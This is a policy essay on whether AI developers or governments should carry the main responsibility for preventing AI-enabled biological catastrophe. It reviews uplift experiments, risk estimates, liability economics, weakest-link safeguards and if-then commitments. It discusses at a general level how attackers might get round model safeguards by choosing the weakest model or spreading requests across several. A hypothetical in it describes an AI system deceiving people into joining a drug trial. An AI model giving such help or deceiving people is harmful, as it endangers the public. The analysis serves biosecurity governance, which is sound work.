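# Should AI Developers or Governments Bear the Main Responsibility for Preventing AI-Enabled Biological Catastrophe?

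## How AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe, and who could stop it

A biological catastrophe is an outbreak that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. No terrorist has come close to causing one. Much of the knowledge needed to cause one is also used to develop vaccines and gene therapies, so biologists call much of their field dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm.

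AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe because general-purpose models can now answer many specialist questions in biology better than most specialists. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The heads of those three companies and senior figures from Microsoft and Meta have signed an open letter warning of AI-derived biological weapons and asking for more safeguards, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain*.

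Developers and governments can both act to prevent such a weapon, and so can other private actors, including insurers, foundations and firms that make synthetic DNA. How to divide the work among them depends on where someone could interrupt an attack and how much AI adds to the attacker's capabilities. Experts disagree more about AI's contribution than public warnings suggest.

### From intent to outbreak

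Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, and could fail at any of these points. In general terms, the path has six stages.

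| Stage | What an attacker needs | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A feasible aim and a way to avoid notice | Developers, where the attacker uses their models; police and intelligence services |
| Design | A choice of pathogen, perhaps with changes to it | Developers; makers of specialised biological software |
| Obtaining material | Genetic material, equipment, supplies | DNA suppliers and other vendors |
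| Laboratory work | Skill, time and an equipped workspace | Laboratories and their safety staff; police and intelligence services |
| Release | A working agent and an opportunity | Police and intelligence services |
| Spread | Transmission that outruns the response | The health system |

An accident involves no malicious planning and usually begins in the laboratory, so the laboratory's precautions are the first safeguard, and the health system has to deal with anything they fail to contain.

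The top of the table covers the work of developers. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, and several have named capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers can train the model to refuse, restrict who gets access, or use a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Much of this depends on voluntary commitments, which a company can change without breaking a law.

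The next safeguard is synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer placing it, before filling it. This is a standard example of a weakest-link problem, in which protection is only as good as the least careful participant. If nine firms turn a buyer away, the buyer needs only a tenth that doesn't screen. Governments can require all suppliers to screen, but a law alone is seldom enough. An agency usually has to turn it into detailed, binding requirements first, a procedure known as rulemaking.

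In practice these actors depend on one another. A person who questions several models and orders from several suppliers may look harmless to each of them, and the pattern appears only when someone combines their records. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes RAND researchers' conclusion that no single entity could build a system to do this. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that developers need threat information from government to build meaningful safeguards, and that government departments need access to advanced commercial models to understand them.

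### Chatbots, agents and biological design tools

Most people who talk about AI mean large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. These models can answer questions asked in ordinary language, such as how a method works or why an experiment might have failed. Biological design tools are narrower. Scientists train them on data such as genomes and protein structures to predict how proteins fold or propose new genetic sequences. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

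Beginners get little from the second kind. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and not being able to make much of the results. According to the same article, language models spread competence widely, but anyone who wanted a dangerous new organism would need design tools. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, reported that 16 AI-written genomes had become working viruses, as Hindustan Times recounted in *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, according to RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

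Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, thinks the design tools matter more. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) writes that a larger share of designs now work when somebody makes them. For proteins meant to bind to a chosen target, the state-of-the-art success rate rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about one in two by 2025. A small team can make real progress at the 2025 rate, whereas one person working for a year at the 2022 rate would make none. He adds that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that their users still need physical supplies.

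Who can intervene depends on which of the two kinds of AI is used. A language model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can read requests, refuse them, close the account and tell the authorities. Most design tools are open-source, and once a university group has put one online, nobody sees what users do with it and nobody can recall it. The same is true of open-weight models, which are general-purpose models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. In both cases, the first to see clearly what an attacker is doing may be the firm that receives an order for DNA.

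The distinction between the two is fading. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may increasingly coordinate several biological tools within one project, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. That would let people use design tools they cannot operate today. It could also give developers back some control, because an agent that runs on a company's servers leaves a record there of the tools it calls.

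### Novices and trained people

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

AI that helps novices increases the number of people who could attempt a biological attack, while AI that helps trained people mostly makes those who could already attempt one more likely to succeed, or able to attempt something worse. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people. The few cases on record fit that concern, though developers can report only the misuse they notice. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five attempts to use its Claude models for biological research that might have aided weapons work, and the people involved were researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic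 says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

A novice planning an attack relies on the AI model for nearly everything and has to buy materials from suppliers who don't know them, so developers and DNA suppliers both have a good chance of stopping the attack. A virologist is harder to spot because their questions resemble ordinary work, the supplier already knows them, and they already have access to a laboratory. Blanket refusals would mostly affect legitimate researchers, and the people best placed to notice something wrong are the virologist's employer and, after a tip-off, the police. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards alone will not slow down a state with a weapons programme. Such a state might be deterred by early detection and the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out, both of which are largely government responsibilities.

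### What the experiments found

People who doubt that chatbots add much risk usually argue that textbook facts have been online for decades without producing a wave of attacks. In their view, would-be attackers are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice and that manuals don't fully capture. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models had acquired some of this knowledge.

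Each question describes a virology experiment and asks, for instance, what went wrong. The candidate has to pick every correct statement from a list of perhaps ten, and a partly right answer earns nothing. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Virologists averaged about 22%, even though the testers gave them only questions from fields in which they claimed expertise. The best teams of experts reached about 40%, and OpenAI's best model of early 2025 scored about 45%.

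This was a test of models answering alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined whether untrained people could draw the same knowledge out of models, using eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with the internet only. Another 47 participants, with scientific or technical backgrounds, each did programming tasks under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

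On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a companion test about human pathogens, the novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, and the experts scored 31.0%. Experts still outscored the novices who used models in molecular biology, and models made no difference in one long virology exercise, perhaps because every participant had received the key scientific paper at the start. Across all tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose between three- and fourfold. The cohorts were small. Most participants who used models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

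The models used alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were leaving help on the table.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and the trial ran for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Participants were taught only safety and, before the assignment, the basics of using a chatbot. They had five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

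Four participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five without (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the data and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

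So few people finished the trial that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit. On the other hand, the organisers simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an actual attacker would have to arrange.

The two studies reached different results even though their participants used much the same generation of models. Sceptics explain the gap by saying that answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 77 participants with models had chosen suitable materials and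 then mostly failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% compared with 21% under the original coding. The models had given bad advice on a step that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the models of 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

The 41% figure is probably an overestimate, since participants who found a workable approach may also have been more skilled in the lab. Better advice in a transcript also doesn't show that a novice could produce a finished sample. Still, the reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence about current models, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat could find more uplift.

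Anthropic's own tests show a similar progression, as Último Segundo reported in *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). A laboratory pilot in 2024 found no evidence that Claude helped with basic procedures. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then applied stricter protections to that model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. The second trial tested only written plans, so it provides little evidence about how much the model would help with laboratory work.

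### How large the risk is

Biological attacks are rare. Abi Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal case of bioterrorism since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical agent in 1995, also tried biological weapons and failed, as did al-Qaeda. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the failures included basic mistakes such as growing a harmless vaccine strain, and he thinks an AI model today could help people avoid some of them.

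Olvera's interviewees give two reasons why biological attacks are rare. The weapons are hard to make, and they work poorly because nobody can aim or time a contagious disease, which may also infect the people who released it. A bomb or a gun works better for almost any purpose, and AI makes those easier to use too. If attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, more knowledge changes little.

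It is unclear how scarce the skill is. Olvera asked two experts how many people in the United States have both the ability and the access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and more with industry included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard the last technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. If Montague is right that they would notice, ordinary laboratory supervision already prevents a good deal of misuse, though it was not designed to stop terrorism.

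Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. Manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, routine procedures weeks to months, and diagnosing undocumented failures years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the easier skills. The laboratory trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the internet-only group kept cells growing, a task the organisers had expected most of them to fail, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

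Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the strongest opposing view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that existing models can already guide a motivated user to a weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the trial's results, at least for novices using that year's models. In August 2026, Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", although capabilities are advancing very fast.

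In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) makes the most explicit attempt to turn such evidence into a probability. The paper covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti begins with the number of people at each level of training and estimates what share could make a virus and what share of those would escape detection. He then multiplies by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic, and the likely deaths.

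Without AI assistance, the yearly probability is estimated at 0.15%. It rises to 1.0% if AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory. The difference is about 12,000 expected deaths a year, before any countermeasures. Most of the increase comes from the number of capable people growing from roughly 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

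Righetti also helped to run the laboratory trial, which bears on his first condition. The trial found no gain in completed work, but the upper end of its margin of error was 2.62 times the control group's 6.6%, a gain of just over ten percentage points. It therefore narrowly fails to rule out a ten-point gain, even for the models of 2025.

Surveys covering broader risks give higher estimates. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk, according to Axios. That category covers far more than biology, and the study defines a catastrophe as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

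Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity grant-maker, has roughly estimated how the risk of a biological catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity divides among possible causes. He assigns most of it to terrorists and other non-state attackers, a smaller part to state weapons programmes, and about 5% to accidents by well-meaning scientists. He thinks past terrorists failed mainly because they lacked the technology, which AI could supply. States have the means, but he thinks they are about as unlikely to use such a weapon on purpose as to use a nuclear one. Their weapons programmes have had many accidents, however, and he attributes more than 80% of the risk from these programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. He warns against taking the numbers literally, and they leave out AI systems that might act on their own, which could matter more than all the other sources.

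The split is one person's judgement, and the historical record can support a different one. The Soviet Union very probably produced large quantities of smallpox for use in a major war, while no terrorist group has managed anything comparable. Which judgement is right affects how companies and governments should divide the work. If poorly resourced attackers are the main danger, most of the effort should go to the early stages of the path, where private companies run most of the activity. If state programmes are the greater danger, more of the burden falls on intelligence, deterrence and public health, where companies can help but have little authority.

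## How to decide who should carry a responsibility

Responsibility for preventing a biological catastrophe has at least five parts: doing the work, setting the standard the work must meet, checking compliance, paying the costs, and answering for failure. People who argue about whether companies or governments should bear the main responsibility often treat it as a single thing.

Different parties can carry different parts of a responsibility. For example, when a supplier screens an order for synthetic DNA, its own staff and software do the screening. A government agency could decide which sequences and customers need a closer look, and an independent auditor could place test orders to see whether the supplier catches them. Customers would pay for this through higher prices, unless taxpayers covered the cost. If a dangerous order got through, the supplier would be accountable if it had ignored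 the agency's standard, and the agency would be accountable if it had set the standard too low.

Where AI safeguards rest on voluntary commitments, the developer is responsible for almost every step. It sets the capability threshold, builds and pays for the safeguard, and judges whether the safeguard is good enough, but it may never be held accountable if the safeguard fails.

People also confuse three questions: who can do the most, who is obliged to act, and who is held accountable if nobody does. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) mentions two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning. The stronger swimmer can do the most. Whether either bystander has a legal duty to jump in depends on the country. If neither does jump in, people may well blame the town for not hiring a lifeguard.

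In biosecurity, too, the company that runs a model can do the most to stop it from helping an attacker, but the law determines whether it must. If nobody acts and an outbreak occurs, a government has to deal with it, even if it never accepted the job of preventing one. So showing that developers can prevent misuse doesn't settle whether they should do so voluntarily or because the law requires it, and a government's duty to protect its citizens doesn't mean that officials should run a model's safety classifiers.

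### Whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

For decades, economists and lawyers have worked on the similar problem of who should bear the cost of accidents. American courts traditionally looked for fault. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the loss it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that loss. A court applying the formula has to work out for itself whether the precaution was worth taking.

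Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed that courts place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. That party, rather than the court, then chooses the precautions. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the sum of three costs: accidents and precautions, the burden of losses that fall on people who cannot spread them, and the running of the legal system.

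In 2003, a court in Venice made the education authorities pay after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym and was badly hurt. The authorities could control the risk, buy stronger glass and take out insurance, whereas the girl could only have avoided it by staying away from the class.

For biological attacks, the cheapest avoider depends on the control. If a novice asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, it is probably the developer, which already handles the request and can refuse at little expense, while the police would have to spend far more to find the same person later. If the person asking is a virologist, refusing would impede more research, and the cheapest avoider may be the virologist's own laboratory. Once an outbreak has begun, no company can organise vaccination or quarantine, however much it spends.

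Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the test assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone, with a fixed amount of care. This is a serious weakness here because no one can guarantee that they will stop a biological attack alone. Even if a developer refuses every dangerous request, the attacker can turn to a textbook or another model.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also found that both parties can take too few precautions even when either could prevent the harm alone. The parties often don't know each other's costs, so neither can tell in advance which of them a court would hold liable, and any precaution one takes also reduces the other's chance of having to pay. A developer might count on DNA suppliers to catch whatever its classifier misses, while the suppliers count on the developer. A regulator can remove the temptation to rely on the other party by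 fining anyone who breaks a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, and they leave aside the danger that an industry will capture its regulator.

### Paying afterwards or obeying rules beforehand

A society can control a dangerous activity through liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, or through regulation, which sets the precautions they must take in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

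The case for liability is that it can lead a company to take the best amount of care for society without anyone telling it what to do. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and the harm is *h*. The best amount of care is the one that minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A company that must always pay for the harm minimises the same total. But if its assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm, it can't lose more than *y*, so it minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

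Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of an $8 trillion pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society's expected saving is $8 billion a year. A company with $500 billion to lose would save only $500 million in expected damages, half the cost of the safeguard, so it would have no financial reason to buy it. A company with $3.5 trillion to lose would save $3.5 billion, so it would buy this safeguard but reject an equally effective one costing $5 billion, even though society would still gain from it.

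The figure of $8 trillion is plausible. A medical paper, *Direct Detection of Glycated Human Serum Albumin and Hyperglycosylated IgG3 in Serum*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States more than $16 trillion, about 90% of a year's output. *The global economic burden of COVID-19 disease*, a systematic review, puts the cost much lower, at about 9% of GDP, or roughly $8 trillion if that share held worldwide. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had a market value of about $3.5 trillion according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*, but shareholders would sell and wipe out much of that value long before any victim collected. Insurance would add little, because the most commercial cover that any one company can assemble is about $20 billion, according to Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

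Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he concludes that inability to pay is not the main distortion in large developers' behaviour. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He thinks the race for market share, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to others matter more. He may be right about those pressures, but he measures ability to pay against a $20 billion accident, and a pandemic could cost several hundred times as much. No developer could pay damages that large, so inability to pay would distort developers' behaviour in addition to the pressures he describes.

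Shavell's test of whether injurers might escape a lawsuit also counts against relying on liability. Investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used, or whether it had made any difference. In theory, a court can correct for this by raising damages, so that injurers who pay in only one case out of four pay four times the harm. But nobody could pay even the original damages for a pandemic, so raising them wouldn't solve the problem.

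The remaining factors are less clear-cut. Developers know their own models better than any agency does, which favours liability because it lets them choose the precautions. Governments know more about who is trying to obtain weapons, and they can classify what they know. Running costs matter little when the potential losses are this large. Liability is normally cheaper to run for rare accidents, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. But even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an $8 trillion pandemic has an expected cost of $8 billion a year, presumably far more than an inspectorate would need.

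Shavell concluded that activities posing significant hazards to health generally call for direct regulation, but he didn't think it should replace liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulation falls short because regulators know too little about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Because they fail for different reasons, using both usually works better than using either alone.

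In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) puts liability first. He accepts that no court could enforce damages for a true catastrophe, so he proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, which causes each of them $100,000 in harm. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected catastrophic loss is $2 billion, and each victim would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then have a reason to take the larger risk into account while it can still pay.

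Weil also argues that regulators mostly enforce precautions that already exist, while a company that expects to pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones. This is a serious point, because nobody yet knows how to make AI fully safe. But his proposal would require changes to the law, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and hesitate to award large multiples of the actual harm.

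The proposal fits biological weapons particularly badly. Weil himself says it won't work for catastrophes that aren't preceded by smaller, compensable harms. A blocked attempt, such as the five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, injures nobody, so nobody can sue over it. A successful attempt with a contagious agent may harm millions without any smaller harm first. A botched release that infected a few people could be such a harm, but a government would be unwise to count on one. Lawmakers have other options, such as requiring insurance or following nuclear law, which caps what operators owe and leaves the public to bear the rest.

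### Weakest links, best shots and sums

These tests mostly concern one injurer at a time. Protection against a pandemic comes from many organisations, and how their efforts combine affects what each must do. Such protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped provide it, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that two other cases matter in practice. In the table, *X* is the protection everyone enjoys and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *n* participants' contributions.

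| Type | Formula | What sets the level of protection | Controls that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | The least careful participant | Safeguards on comparable models; synthesis screening; laboratory containment |
| Best shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | The single best effort | Inventing a vaccine; designing a classifier that others can copy; uncovering a plot |
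| Sum of efforts | *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Everyone's effort together | Outbreak monitoring; hospital capacity; stockpiles |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three types with a city under attack. If the strength of its wall depends on the total labour of the builders, efforts add up. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, that point decides the outcome. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest counts. One project can involve more than one type. A single team can invent a vaccine, for example, but making enough doses takes many factories.

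Best-shot goods need the most outside help, because once one party looks likely to succeed, the others have little reason to try. A government or foundation can solve this by paying a good team, without binding anyone else. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by much less in weakest-link cases, since anyone who slacks also reduces their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and, as predicted, found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games.

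Voluntary safeguards seem more likely to work when the participants are alike. In Varian's analysis, identical participants in a weakest-link system choose the right level of effort however many there are. When their costs and benefits differ, the one with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for all. The rest have no reason to do more, because their extra effort protects nobody. A larger group is then more likely to contain a very careless member. AI developers differ widely in money, staff and attitude to risk, and makers of biological design tools are even more scattered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, though many do different jobs and an attacker could not simply swap one for another.

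Varian also concluded that the legal rule for a weakest-link system should set a level of care for everyone and charge the losses to whoever falls below it. If one participant had to pay for every failure, the others would stop taking care because they would be fully compensated, and one careless participant is enough to make the system fail. Since nobody could pay for the losses from a pandemic, a regulator would have to enforce that level of care beforehand, with fines or licences.

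### Five models, one of them weak

To apply this to AI safeguards, suppose five models are equally good at biology. Four block 95% of requests for dangerous help and the fifth blocks 10%, so an attacker who picks the fifth gets 90% of the help they ask for. If the other four developers improve their safeguards to block every such request, the attacker still gets 90%. If the fifth developer improves its safeguards to block 95%, the attacker gets only 5%.

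The average block rate is a misleading measure of protection here. The five models block 78% of dangerous requests on average. Making the best four block every such request would raise the average to 82%, but it wouldn't hinder this attacker, who uses the weakest model.

The example assumes that the attacker can find the weakest model and is free to use it. An attacker who chose a model at random would get 22% of the help they wanted, and perfecting the safeguards on the other four would reduce that to 18%. Careful developers can therefore reduce the help such an attacker gets by improving their own models, but they would reduce it more by persuading the fifth developer to catch up.

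It also assumes that the models are equally capable. If the fifth gave answers only half as useful, 90% of its help would be worth 45% of a better model's. Many real cases lie between the pure types. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* includes a formula for them, *X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. The contributions are ranked from smallest to largest, and each is given a weight. In a pure weakest-link case, the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others have a weight of zero. In a simple sum, every weight is one. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) uses the term "weaker link" for cases in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still matter.

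The 5% figure also assumes that the attacker uses only one model or that all five block the same requests. If each model independently misses a random 5% of requests, an attacker who sends every request to all five will get answers to about 23% of them. Developers who want to prevent this have to share information about suspicious users, because a common standard for each model would not be enough.

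Finally, the example leaves out what safeguards do besides blocking requests and what attackers need besides a model's help. In practice a developer may close an attacker's account or call the police, so it is risky for an attacker to try a well-guarded model before others. The attacker also has to get through the later stages, where further barriers can lower the chance of success. If 90% of attackers get the help they want from a model and DNA suppliers turn away 90% of attackers, only 9% pass both barriers, provided that success at one doesn't make success at the other more likely. Chan and colleagues argue for layered defence on similar grounds, with each party's responsibilities in proportion to what it controls.

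Even with these qualifications, the next improvement should come from the fifth developer, which can reduce the risk more easily than anyone else but has shown the least interest in doing so. The other four can offer it their classifier, which would turn a weakest-link problem into something closer to a best-shot one, but they can't force it to accept. Whoever sets and enforces the standard needs authority over all five developers, and no national government has that authority if the fifth is abroad.

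### Who may decide how much risk the public bears

Economic tests can show how to reach a given level of safety at the lowest cost. They are less useful for deciding what that level should be or whose losses count. Pardolesi and Tassone stress that Calabresi never treated efficiency as the overriding value. He wanted courts to weigh welfare together with justice and fairness, and he thought economics was poorly suited to answering basic moral questions.

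Setting a capability threshold involves a moral judgment. Any threshold short of a ban leaves some risk, and most of the people who bear that risk are not the developer's customers, never agreed to it and gain little from the sales. A developer that sets a stricter threshold also makes a moral judgment, because it decides which scientists may use a powerful research tool.

Fear of disaster is not enough to make a company choose as the public would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy advanced AI, where a failure ruins both. Let *I* be the cost of deployment, *D* the loss each company suffers if deployment fails, and *π* the chance that it succeeds. A company that accounts for its own possible ruin will deploy once the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Deployment is in the two companies' joint interest only if the prize exceeds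 (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, because a failure would ruin the rival too.

With *I* at 10, *D* at 100 and *π* at 0.9, the company goes ahead for any prize above about 22, even though the joint threshold is about 33. The model has only two players and isn't about biology, but the same reasoning applies more strongly when billions of other people are at risk. This is a reason not to let developers set the standard alone, even if they are sincere and careful.

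Here, a decision about public risk is legitimate if the people who bear the risk can find out about it, challenge it and replace those who made it. Elected governments meet those conditions better than companies do, at least in principle. A government meets them poorly if it keeps its safety standards secret or hands them to officials who can't evaluate a model. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, treats knowledge and enforceable authority, both of which public oversight needs, as a single theme. That theme came up in 13 of 38 safety papers that tried to connect the two fields, but in only 1 of 21 such ethics papers.

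Legitimacy matters far more for deciding how much risk to accept than for building the safeguards. Few people would object to a private company building the classifier, just as few object to private companies building aircraft, but many more would object if the company alone decided how many deaths to risk. A government can set the acceptable level of risk and let developers choose the methods, which they know more about. This still leaves out foreigners, who would also be exposed to the disease but can't vote in the country where the developer is based.

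## The argument that private actors can avert most of the risk

A government can limit how much risk the public bears only if it acts before the danger arrives. Some people who work on AI safety expect governments to be late, and think developers can prevent a good deal of harm in the meantime. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that private actors can avert most of the risk, but several writers hold parts of one. Put together, it has five premises:

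1. Developers control the models that could help an attacker.
2. Developers see what their models can do, and how people misuse them, before anyone else does.
3. Developers can change a safeguard in days.
4. Developers have the money and the specialists.
5. The most dangerous period may come before binding rules do.

The conclusion is that most of the achievable reduction in risk lies with private actors.

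This argument comes mostly from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their ties to Anthropic mean neither is neutral, and Karnofsky pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he is married to the company's president. They also don't fully accept the argument's conclusion. Karnofsky said in the same interview that he sees no way to bring the risk from AI down to a low level without government policy. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he now wants the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

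### If-then commitments

Developers' control over their models reduces risk only if they use it, and competition gives them reasons not to. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on a way to counter that pressure. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready.

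His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

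Nobody can test for this capability directly, since that would mean asking people to make and release a weapon. Developers have to rely on laboratory trials, which are slow, or written questions, which are much easier than the real task. A model that fails the questions is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the protections starting when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

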